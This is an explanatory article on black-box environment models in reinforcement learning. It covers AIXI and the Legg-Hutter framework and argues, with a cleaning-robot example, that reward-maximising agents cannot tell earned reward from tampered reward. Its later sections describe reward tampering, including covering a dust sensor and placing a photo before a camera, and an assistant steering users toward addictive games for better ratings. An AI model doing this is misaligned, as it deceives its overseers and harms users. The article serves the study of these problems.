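# Treating the environment as a black box: reinforcement learning, reward tampering and what the model leaves out

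## What is a black-box model of the environment?

A black-box model of an environment describes the world only by its responses to an agent. For anything the agent might do, the model gives the probability of each possible response, but it leaves out the mechanism that produces the response. Such models are common in the theory of rational agents and in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. They make the theory very general. Their drawback is clearest in reward tampering, where an agent gains reward by improperly influencing the process that produces it, because that process is part of the mechanism the model leaves out.

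A simple example is a cleaning robot that gets its reward from a dust sensor. Every minute its control program picks one of two actions, sweep or wait. The sensor then reads "clean" or "dusty", and a small circuit turns "clean" into a reward of 1 and "dusty" into a reward of 0. The control program is the agent, the part of the model that chooses actions. The environment is everything that receives those actions and returns something. It includes the room, but also the brushes, battery, sensor and reward circuit, even though they share a chassis with the control program. Each minute the agent receives a percept, which here consists of a sensor reading (the observation) and a reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule, such as "sweep until the sensor reads clean, then wait", that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, after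 any history.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, draw the boundary between agent and environment where the agent's absolute control ends. A cleaning robot, for example, controls whether it tries to sweep but not whether the floor ends up clean. They always place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The rest of the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that a pre-processing step, such as software that smooths sensor readings, can go on either side, and that basic quantities such as value functions, which measure expected future reward, depend on where it goes.

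### The definition

The framework owes much of its present form to Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine at all, so they assumed as little as they could about the world the machine acts in. Actions and percepts come from finite sets. The environment is a function $\mu$ that gives the probability of the next percept:

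$$\mu(e_t \mid a_1 e_1\, a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}\, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the percept that follows, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. (Legg and Hutter let the environment move first, which makes no difference here.) This is the complete definition, and it has no term for a room or a floor.

To get the probability of a whole run of percepts, one multiplies the one-step probabilities, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do:

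$$\mu(e_1 \dots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \mu(e_i \mid a_1 e_1 \dots a_{i-1} e_{i-1}\, a_i)$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the environment does not come from a joint distribution over actions and percepts, so $\mu$ gives the probabilities of what follows if the robot sweeps, but not the probability that it will sweep. The one restriction is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take, a condition that *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) places on "chronological" environments.

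For the robot, with two actions and two steps, the function fits in a small table.

| History so far | Next action | Probability of "clean", reward 1 | Probability of "dusty", reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | sweep | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| none | wait | 0 | 1 |
| sweep, "clean" | sweep | 1 | 0 |
| sweep, "clean" | wait | 1 | 0 |
| sweep, "dusty" | sweep | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| sweep, "dusty" | wait | 0 | 1 |
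| wait, "dusty" | sweep | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| wait, "dusty" | wait | 0 | 1 |

A "clean" reading after a first-step wait has probability zero, so the table needs no rows for that history. The table is enough to calculate any policy's expected total reward. Sweeping twice gives an expected reward of 0.8 at the first step and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 at the second, for a total of 1.76. Waiting and then sweeping gives an expected total of 0.8.

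Some of these rows describe things a given robot may never do, but they still belong in the table. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the environment, which covers every possible sequence of actions, from the stream of actions and percepts that one agent and one environment generate together. In their example, one action randomly resets a hidden bit, the other holds it fixed, and the agent gets only noisy readings of it. An agent that keeps holding the bit collects more and more readings of the same value, so a full model of the environment must distinguish infinitely many states of evidence. If the agent never holds the bit more than twice in a row, finitely many states are enough to predict everything that happens. But a model fitted to that agent's log, however long, is not necessarily a model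 of the environment.

There is also a version without chance. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the environment as a program $q$. A universal machine $U$, one that can run any program, takes $q$ and a list of actions and returns a list of observations and rewards:

$$U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$$

Hutter uses this form to define AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all such programs at once. A weighted mixture of programs can represent noise. Four programs are enough for the robot's table, each fixing in advance whether a sweep would work at step one and whether a sweep would work at step two if one is still needed. The program in which both would work has weight 0.64, the two in which only one would work have 0.16 each, and the program in which neither would work has 0.04. A robot that sweeps and reads "dusty" can discard the programs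 in which the first sweep works. The remaining programs have a total weight of 0.20, of which 0.16 belongs to the one in which the second sweep works, which gives the table's probability of 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong (2018) proved more generally that, for any finite number of steps, one can move all the randomness of an environment with finitely many states into its starting state without changing anything an agent could observe.

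The percept includes a reward because an agent needs a goal. A built-in goal would limit the agent to one task, and explaining a goal to it would require language. Giving it a number for how good its present situation is requires almost nothing. Legg and Hutter give, as one example, the percepts (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). The task of staying warm is defined entirely by how the environment assigns these rewards, so specifying an environment is enough to set the agent a task.

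They acknowledged that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state and issue the reward. The agent could not have complete control of this system, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever. They made the goal system part of the environment because that was sufficient for measuring intelligence. For the robot, a single function then includes the floor, the sensor and the reward circuit.

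### Two mechanisms, one environment

Suppose the floor starts with loose dust on it, a sweep picks the dust up with probability 0.8, no new dust falls, and the sensor reads the floor correctly. These assumptions produce the table.

Now suppose the floor has ground-in dirt that the brushes cannot move, and the sensor responds only to a film of dust on its own window. When the robot sweeps, vibration from the brush motor shakes the film off with probability 0.8. This produces exactly the same table. After a "clean" reading, the floor is clean in the loose-dust case but still dirty in the dirty-window case. In a black-box model, however, the environment is the function $\mu$, and $\mu$ is the same in both cases, so they count as one environment.

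Armstrong defines two environments as equivalent if, for every policy and every history, they give the same probability to every later history. Every policy therefore earns the same in both, and no experiment the agent could run would distinguish them. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) concludes that an agent can come to know with certainty only what is true in every environment equivalent to its own. The robot can learn that sweeping tends to produce a "clean" reading, but it cannot learn whether the floor is clean, however well it reasons. A person walking into the room could tell at a glance, but only because they have other percepts.

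For some purposes this indifference to mechanism is a convenience. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, are interested in simulated worlds for testing AI systems before release. They call the input-output statistics the "interface", and argue that a tester may pick whichever mechanism suits, since the system under test cannot tell them apart. In their example a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A faithful simulation tracks 13! orderings, about six billion. Rosas and colleagues replace it with a tally of the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which needs roughly 13² states. (The tally works until the robot has been through the whole deck. After that the colours repeat in a known order, and the simulation would have to remember it.)

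Equivalent environments can also differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In one of Armstrong's small environments, the agent chooses once between two actions, and a separate coin toss determines the outcome of each. In another, a single toss made beforehand determines both outcomes. The agent acts only once and sees a fifty-fifty result in both environments, so they are equivalent. But the result it sees settles what the other action would have done only in the single-toss environment. With separate tosses, the other action's outcome remains a matter of probability.

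### Unknown, hidden and unspecified

Whether an environment is a black box does not depend on how much the agent knows about it. Loading the whole table into the robot's memory would not make the environment any less of a black box. Sutton and Barto give the example of a Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still fail to solve. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses the same definition for both the true environment, which the agent does not know, and the model of it that the agent learns.

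A black box also differs from an environment with a hidden state. The simplest model with any kind of state is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a rule for rewards. The agent sees the state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's table is an MDP if we treat the latest reading as the state and the start as "dusty".

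If the sensor in the loose-dust example errs one time in ten, the latest reading no longer works as a state, because the same reading and next action can lead to different predictions. If the robot sweeps and reads "clean", the floor is clean with probability 0.72/0.74, about 0.97. If it then waits, the next reading is "clean" with probability 0.88. If it had instead waited at the first step and read "clean", that reading must have been an error, and after another wait the probability of "clean" is only 0.10. The usual model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the states and the transition probabilities $T$, and adds a distribution $T_0$ over starting states and a probability $O(o \mid s)$ of each observation in each state. The floor is still a variable in the model, although the robot does not see it.

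One gets from a POMDP to a black box by summing over the hidden states:

$$\mu(o_1 \dots o_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t) = \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_t} T_0(s_0) \prod_{k=1}^{t} T(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)\, O(o_k \mid s_k)$$

(Reward counts as part of the observation here.) The sum removes the floor, and we can't recover it from $\mu$, since the dirty window would give the same $\mu$. We can always recover *a* state, though, by using the entire history as one. Rosas and colleagues compare this to Borges's Funes, the man who could forget nothing. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) starts from this construction because a finite MDP seems too narrow for the real world, where the latest percept is almost never all that matters. But no history ever recurs, so there are infinitely many states even when there are few actions and percepts. A history also contains only what has already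 passed between agent and environment. A black box therefore predicts percepts exactly as well as the POMDP behind it but has no variable for the things the percepts are about.

### What the model fixes in advance

The framework is general, but for any $\mu$ it assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that the environment does not advance until the agent acts. When slow decisions matter, Majeed adds a "no-action" action so that the agent can weigh the effects of its delay.

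*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* models a deterministic agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on tapes). Each machine has its own private tapes, and the two share one tape for actions and one for percepts. They interact only through the shared tapes, so the environment can affect the agent only by what it writes on the percept tape.

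The agent can take any action after any history, so $\mu$ must have an entry for every combination, whether or not the action makes sense at that point. Majeed gives the example of a chess player who moves their feet. This doesn't affect the game unless a foot knocks the board over. Both cases are ordinary entries in $\mu$.

Other details vary from author to author, and they may matter more than people assume. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) compares four versions of the framework that differ only in whether agents and environments may use chance. Alexander and Pedersen found that some versions cannot be converted into others, in the sense they define, in a way that always preserves which of two agents does better.

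Finally, the model treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. *AIXIjs* calls the model "implicitly dualistic" for this reason and notes that a real agent is embedded in its environment. The robot's control program runs on a chip that draws power from the battery and gathers dust, but $\mu$ returns only percepts, so it cannot describe a change to the chip.

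## Why does reinforcement learning use it?

Reinforcement learning can leave out the inside of the environment because the agent tries to maximise observed reward, the number it actually receives, and the inside has no bearing on that objective. This can be proved in a few lines.

### Why the mechanism drops out

Let $h_i = a_1 e_1 \dots a_i e_i$ be the history after $i$ steps, and let $\pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ picks action $a_i$ next. A particular history of $m$ steps comes about when the policy makes each of its choices and the environment gives each of its responses, so its probability is

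$$P(h_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\, \mu(e_i \mid h_{i-1} a_i)$$

The rewards are part of the percepts, so the history already contains them. To get the policy's value, meaning its expected total reward, one multiplies each history's probability by its total reward and adds up the results:

$$V^\pi_\mu = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m)\,(r_1 + \dots + r_m)$$

The right-hand side contains only the policy, $\mu$ and numbers that appear in the history. If two mechanisms produce the same $\mu$, every policy has the same value under both, so the same policy is best.

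Take the cleaning robot and the policy "sweep, then wait if the sensor reads clean and sweep again if it doesn't". With probability 0.8 the first sweep works and the robot collects a total of 2. With probability 0.16 only the second sweep works and it collects 1. Otherwise it collects nothing. The value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 1.76, the same as for sweeping twice, and it is 1.76 whether the floor has loose dust or the sensor has a dirty window. The robot's owner may well care which it is, since in the dirty-window case no policy ever cleans anything. But the state of the floor is not in the history, and the derivation only covers objectives that one can calculate from the history. (A utility function defined on the floor itself would fall outside it.)

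Within that limit the argument is robust. For example, it does not depend on how one weighs early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that pays a reward equal to the agent's last action, 0 or 1. One agent acts at random. Another always picks 0 for the first 100 steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and then acts at random. The random agent does better early on, the other does better in the middle, and in the long run they are level, so the choice between them depends on one's time preferences. The usual way to express these preferences is to multiply the reward at step $i$ by $\gamma^i$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This changes the value of each history, but that value still does not depend on the mechanism that produced the history.

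In an MDP, the current state does the work of the history. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook that sets up the framework, defines an MDP's dynamics by a single function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability of the next state and reward given the current state and action. One can compute anything else about the environment from $p$. A learning algorithm doesn't even need $p$, because samples from it will do. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward to come after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves this estimate towards

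$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The update uses one state, one action, one reward and the next state. Sutton and Barto's examples include a bioreactor (a vat of nutrients and bacteria), where the actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, and a robot arm, where the actions are motor voltages. The same update could be used for both, although it contains nothing about bacteria or motors.

### AIXI

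So far $\mu$ has been fixed, but an agent usually starts out not knowing it. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, defines mathematically how an agent should act when it knows only that some program could compute the environment's responses.

AIXI treats every program $q$ for a universal machine $U$ as a hypothesis about the environment. It gives each program a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a version of Occam's razor. As the agent acts, it discards every program whose output differs from the percepts it has received. It then looks ahead to a final step $m$, works out how much reward each surviving program would give for each possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest weighted total. As a formula:

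$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that fit both the past and one possible future. The bracket is the reward in that future. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step, given what the agent would know by then.

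Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three programs existed for the cleaning robot.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8/64 | "clean" after every sweep, "dusty" after every wait |
| B | 5 | 2/64 | "clean" after every wait, "dusty" after every sweep |
| C | 6 | 1/64 | as in A, except that the first sweep reads "dusty" |

With three steps to go, sweeping first has an expected total of 29/11 (about 2.6) and waiting first has 23/11 (about 2.1), so the robot sweeps. If the sensor then reads "dusty", program A is ruled out, B has two thirds of the remaining weight and C has one third. Waiting is now worth 5/3 and sweeping 4/3, so the robot waits. Part of that 5/3 comes from the chance to recover, because if the sensor reads "dusty" again after waiting, only C is left and the robot sweeps.

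AIXI uses the programs in its mixture only for their output, although they also have internal workings. One program might simulate loose dust on a floor and another a film on a sensor window. If the two always print the same percepts, only their combined weight affects AIXI's choices.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weighting. For an agent with policy $\pi$, it is

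$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. An agent scores highly if it collects a lot of reward across many environments, and simpler environments count more. By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence. It plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess is complex enough to have little weight.

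Legg and Hutter point out that AIXI has the highest possible score. This is close to true by definition. Value is linear in the environment, so a weighted sum of an agent's values across environments equals its value in the weighted mixture of those environments, and AIXI maximises expected reward in such a mixture. (AIXI as written above plans to a fixed last step, so the argument requires a version that counts rewards as the measure does.) The guarantee applies only to the weighted average. In any one environment, an agent built with the right answer can do better because it has nothing to learn.

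AIXI has two other properties that its proponents have cited as evidence of optimality. It is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in some. It is also self-optimising, which means that if a single policy can approach the best possible performance in every environment of a class as its lifetime grows, AIXI can too. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. They also showed that a stronger, weighted version holds only relative to a chosen universal machine, because the machine determines which programs are short and therefore the weights. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the same dependence in their measure but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

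AIXI is also uncomputable. No algorithm can find every program that fits the history, because none can decide in general whether a program will ever produce its next output. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing program length with a measure that also counts running time. Researchers have built approximations of AIXI over narrower classes of environments, and one approximation learned to play a partially observable version of Pac-Man.

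The theory still serves as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood. That seems fair for the definition of the agent, but less so for the claim that this agent is the best one.

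### State as prediction

AIXI keeps its entire history, and a practical agent needs something more compact. A hidden state such as "the floor is clean" would be more compact, but it would put the environment's mechanism back into the model. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) showed how to avoid this by using a state that consists only of predictions about future observations.

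A predictive state representation is built from tests, which are sequences of actions and observations that might come next. The probability of a test is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The representation stores the probabilities of a few "core" tests, chosen so that they determine the probability of every other test.

The robot whose sensor errs one time in ten makes a good example. Let $p$ be the probability that the sensor will read "clean" if the robot waits. At the start the floor is dusty, so $p$ is 0.10. The probability of reading "clean" after a sweep is then $0.72 + 0.2p$, or 0.74. If the robot does sweep and the sensor reads "clean", the new value of $p$ is

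$$p' = \frac{0.63 + 0.2p}{0.72 + 0.2p} = \frac{0.65}{0.74} \approx 0.88$$

The model with a hidden floor also gives 0.88. This version has no floor, and each quantity in it is the probability of a reading. The coefficients here come from the hidden-state model, but one could also estimate them from a long enough log of actions and readings.

Littman and colleagues proved that a linear representation of this kind, where each test's probability is a weighted sum of the core tests' probabilities, never needs more predictions than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. The robot's POMDP has two states, and two predictions are enough. If the robot waits, the probability of "clean" is $p$ and the probability of "dusty" is $1 - p$. Leaving out the mechanism therefore does not make the state larger. Littman and colleagues also argue that such states may be easier to learn and less dependent on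 an accurate prior model, because they refer to data the agent actually gets.

### The boundary and the reward

Treating the environment as a black box requires a boundary between it and the agent. Sutton and Barto place this boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, so even an animal's muscles and skeleton belong to the environment. The boundary can also depend on the problem. In their driving example, the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of where to go. One robot may even contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of the state that a low-level agent faces. The choice of boundary can affect theoretical results as well as convenience. Jiang found that the same analysis can yield different performance guarantees for two equivalent formulations of one problem.

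The reward is always computed outside the agent, so the agent cannot simply set its value. But the agent's actions can influence anything in the environment, including the circuit that computes the reward, which makes reward tampering possible.

Sutton and Barto use the term "reward hypothesis" for the idea that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. In their examples, a robot learning to walk gets a reward for forward motion, and a robot in a maze gets a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out. They warn against rewarding intermediate achievements, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game.

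Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize the hypothesis in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on work by Michael Bowling and others that identified exactly when it holds. Bowling's group defined a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes. They proved that a reward depending only on the current transition can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns timing.

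Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. The first axiom, completeness, requires that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equally good. Abel and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, for example when comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. Another axiom, independence, rules out some common attitudes to risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options, so under the axiom the preference should not change.

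Abel and colleagues do not want to abandon reward, but they ask designers to notice what they give up by using it and to consider other ways of expressing goals. Their objections also mostly leave designers free to treat the environment as a black box. For example, a designer who dislikes risk could score whole sequences of rewards by some rule other than their expected total, and could still ignore the environment's mechanism because the score would depend only on the history.

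Another dogma that "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" identifies is the field's habit of modelling environments carefully and agents hardly at all. The paper notes that the environment has a standard mathematical model, the MDP, but the agent has no comparable one. It adds that researchers struggle even to define the difference between "model-based" agents, which use a model of the environment's dynamics, and "model-free" agents, which do not.

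### The price in computation

The derivation above establishes which policy is best, but not how long an agent will take to find it. Ignoring structure can make that search very slow. In *A Limitation on Black-Box Dynamics Approaches to Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025) proved this for methods that use the dynamics, real or modelled, only to generate transitions. This class includes both model-based and model-free methods, among them Q-learning, methods that adjust a policy directly, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans ahead by simulating moves.

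*Computational limitations in Artificial Intelligence algorithms*, a doctoral thesis (Pinon, 2025), gives the proof. It places an interface between the method and the problem. The method can request a transition from any state it has reached, and it receives the reward. Instead of the next state itself, it receives a reference number, which it can use to continue from that state, and the output of a learned function, such as an estimate of the state's value. The function must treat all the coordinates of a state alike, so that reordering them in both the training data and the query leaves the output unchanged. This is a natural condition for a learner with no prior knowledge of what the coordinates mean.

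Each problem in the family lasts $H$ steps and has a hidden password of $H - 2$ binary digits. A coin toss at the start sends the agent down one of two branches. In the easy branch, its actions have no effect and it always reaches the rewarding state. In the hard branch, it enters a password, one digit per step, and the final state marks each digit as right or wrong. The agent gets a reward only if every digit is right, in which case the final state is identical to the one at the end of the easy branch.

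A person who could read the final state would need only one failed attempt, because they could see which digits were wrong and flip them. A method restricted to the interface cannot do this, because it cannot distinguish between final states in the hard branch. The training data contain only states from which the agent has already acted, and in those the marks are still blank. Swapping the "right" and "wrong" coordinates for any digit therefore leaves the data unchanged. The symmetry condition then requires the learned function to give the same output before and after the swap, and a series of such swaps can turn any final state into any other. The method therefore learns from a failed attempt only that this particular password earned nothing.

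The method has to guess the password, and at $H = 50$ there are about 280 trillion possibilities. Pinon proves that if a method's number of calls to the interface grows more slowly than $2^H$, it returns a suboptimal policy with probability at least 1/3 on some problem in the family.

A very simple method avoids this difficulty. It acts at random for a while and picks a rewarding final state as its goal, which the easy branch makes easy to find. It then learns to predict which action the agent took between a given current state and final state, and follows those predictions towards the goal. With high probability, it solves every problem in the family in a number of steps polynomial in $H$. A second method learns a model of the dynamics, breaks it into constraints and passes these to a standard solver.

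Pinon tested the simple method and the solver-based one against standard methods at horizons of up to 50 steps. Two model-free methods, Fitted Q-iteration (a variant of Q-learning) and Proximal Policy Optimization (a widely used method for adjusting policies), each had 50,000 trajectories, and AlphaZero had simulations equivalent to 150,000. The simple method had 1,000 and the solver-based one at most 2,000. As the horizon grew, the model-free methods soon failed, doing no better than random search followed by copying the best attempt. The simple and solver-based methods kept succeeding at much longer horizons.

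This result covers a constructed family of problems, and Pinon gives no general conditions for when the same difficulty arises elsewhere. It also concerns a different black box from $\mu$. The methods that avoid the difficulty have no access to a mechanism behind their percepts. They learn from the same sampled trajectories as the other methods, but they use the contents of the states, while the others use only values and rewards. An environment specified only by its inputs and outputs can still have a lot of usable structure in those outputs.

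Other partial remedies include computing gradients through a learned model, which works best when the dynamics are smooth, and learning the learning algorithm itself from related tasks. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) identifies a related weakness in methods that learn values by making them consistent from one sampled state to the next, as Q-learning does. The thesis version combines many independent logic puzzles into one, with reward only for solving them all. The dynamics are known in advance, since each action fills in the next variable, yet the time the value-learning algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of puzzles. Learning which states the agent can reach from which others, the idea behind the simple method above, does not help here. A conventional logic solver does much better because it deduces a new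 constraint from each failure and so eventually treats the puzzles separately.

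## Why can it not separate earned reward from tampered reward?

A history contains the rewards an agent received, but not how the reward process produced them. Two worlds can therefore have identical histories even though the agent does useful work in one and fools a sensor in the other.

### Two worlds with the same rewards

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a dusty room every morning and takes one of two actions. Action 1 is an ordinary sweep, which cleans the room with probability 0.8. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the sweep succeeds and 0 if it fails. Action 2 always gives a reward of 1. In world A, action 2 covers the dust sensor, which then reads "clean" while the room stays dirty. In world B, action 2 runs a better vacuum, which always cleans the room. Overnight the dust returns and, in world A, someone uncovers the sensor, so every day starts the same way.

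Intended reward is the number the designer would assign to what actually happened. Because the designer wants a clean room, the intended reward for action 2 is 0 in world A and 1 in world B.

| | Expected observed reward, both worlds | Expected intended reward, world A | Expected intended reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As with the loose dust and the dirty window, the two worlds have the same input-output function $\mu$, so the robot cannot learn by experiment which one it is in. If it initially gives world A probability $w$, Bayes' rule leaves $w$ unchanged whatever the robot observes. A robot that maximised expected intended reward would choose action 2 only if $w$ were below 0.2, and it could get $w$ only from its prior.

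One can still ask which policy does the least damage. Let $p$ be the expected share of days on which the robot picks action 2. This share is the same in both worlds, even if the policy depends on the history. In world A the best policy always sweeps and gets 0.8 a day, while the robot gets $0.8(1-p)$. In world B the best policy always picks action 2 and gets 1 a day, while the robot gets $0.8(1-p) + p$. The daily losses are

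$$L_A = 0.8p, \qquad L_B = 0.2(1-p)$$

As $p$ rises, $L_A$ grows and $L_B$ shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens at $p = 0.2$, where both are 0.16, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 0.16. Always sweeping risks a loss of 0.2, and always picking action 2, as a maximiser of observed reward does, risks 0.8.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe the difficulty as telling a message from what it refers to. Suppose a designer sends a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory and leaves the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was that the reward was sent. No observation can refute this, because the reward was sent regardless of what else pleased the designer.

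### When the agent could know

We can add a camera above the door, out of reach of action 2, and include its picture in the robot's observation. After action 2, the picture shows a dirty floor in world A and a clean one in world B. The two worlds now have different input-output functions, so trying action 2 once is enough to tell them apart.

The rewards, however, have not changed. Action 2 still gives a reward of 1 a day and sweeping gives 0.8 on average, so a robot that maximises observed reward picks action 2 every day in both worlds. Over 100 days in world A, it loses 80 units of intended reward. A robot whose objective was a clean floor in the picture would lose 0.8 on the day it tried action 2 and then go back to sweeping. Both robots can have the same information and make the same predictions about the floor, but the first keeps covering the sensor because its objective does not include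 the floor.

Without the camera, the unavoidable loss of 0.16 comes from missing information, so a better objective would not remove it. The loss of 0.8 a day with the camera is caused by the objective and would remain even with more information.

Changing the objective requires someone to specify which pictures count as a clean floor, and the robot might learn to put a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. A world with a clean floor and a world with the photograph would then produce identical percepts, this time including the pictures.

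Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that the incentive does not depend on ignorance. In their model, intended reward depends on a hidden state and observed reward depends only on the observation. They assume that one manipulating action is always available and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while actions that work on the task have an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. An agent that manipulates forever gets a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that anyone could get. An agent that works on the task for one step can expect at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, even if it manipulates forever afterwards. The difference is at least

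$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

For the robot, this is 0.2. The inequality holds in every hidden state, so it would hold even for an agent that could see the hidden state. But it depends on the task not always giving full reward. If the sweep always worked, both actions would give a reward of 1 and the robot would have no reason to prefer covering the sensor.

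### What the designer cannot define

A black-box model does not stop an agent from discovering tampering. Covering the sensor is an action like any other, and $\mu$ includes its effect on future rewards. A Q-learning robot that tries both actions often enough will learn that action 2 yields more reward.

To forbid tampering, penalise it or even count how often it happens, the designer must say which behaviour counts as tampering, and $\mu$ contains nothing to define it with. A rule against action 2 prevents tampering in world A but gives up a better vacuum in world B. A rule against covering the sensor can't be written in terms of $\mu$, because the model doesn't include a sensor.

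Adding states to the model is not enough either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that you cannot tell from a standard MDP whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone must first identify the part of the environment that implements the reward function and state the conditions under which it should work. In one of their gridworlds, stepping on certain tiles changes how much reward the agent gets for delivering rocks or diamonds. If the tiles represent the settings of the agent's reward program, stepping on them is tampering. But the same transitions and rewards could describe a board game with bonus squares, where stepping on those squares is good play.

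A hidden state makes it possible to define tampering, but the definition depends on how the modeller describes the world. Africa and Ting call an action "task-focused" if it affects the observation only through the state. If the state describes just the floor, covering the sensor is not task-focused, because it changes the reading without changing the floor. But a modeller might reasonably add "sensor covered" to the state. Covering the sensor then affects the reading only through the state, so it counts as task-focused. Causal definitions of tampering address this by explicitly marking the parts of the reward process.

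### The assumption of secure feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a DeepMind platform for studying tampering. It criticises standard models for assuming that feedback is secure, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the reward the task specifies. It also criticises them for using one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to teach it.

Feedback in ordinary simulators is secure by construction because the reward reaches the learner through a separate channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. It can also be reasonable to assume that feedback is secure in physical systems, for example when a robot works in one area and the computer that calculates its rewards is somewhere else. Kumar and colleagues think that many reinforcement learning deployments at the time of their writing met the assumption in this way.

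It is much less plausible when people provide the feedback. In their main example, an automated personal assistant learns from its user's ratings. It could get higher ratings by steering the user towards addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. The designer cannot simply keep the assistant away from its reward process, because the user is part of that process and the assistant's job is to interact with the user.

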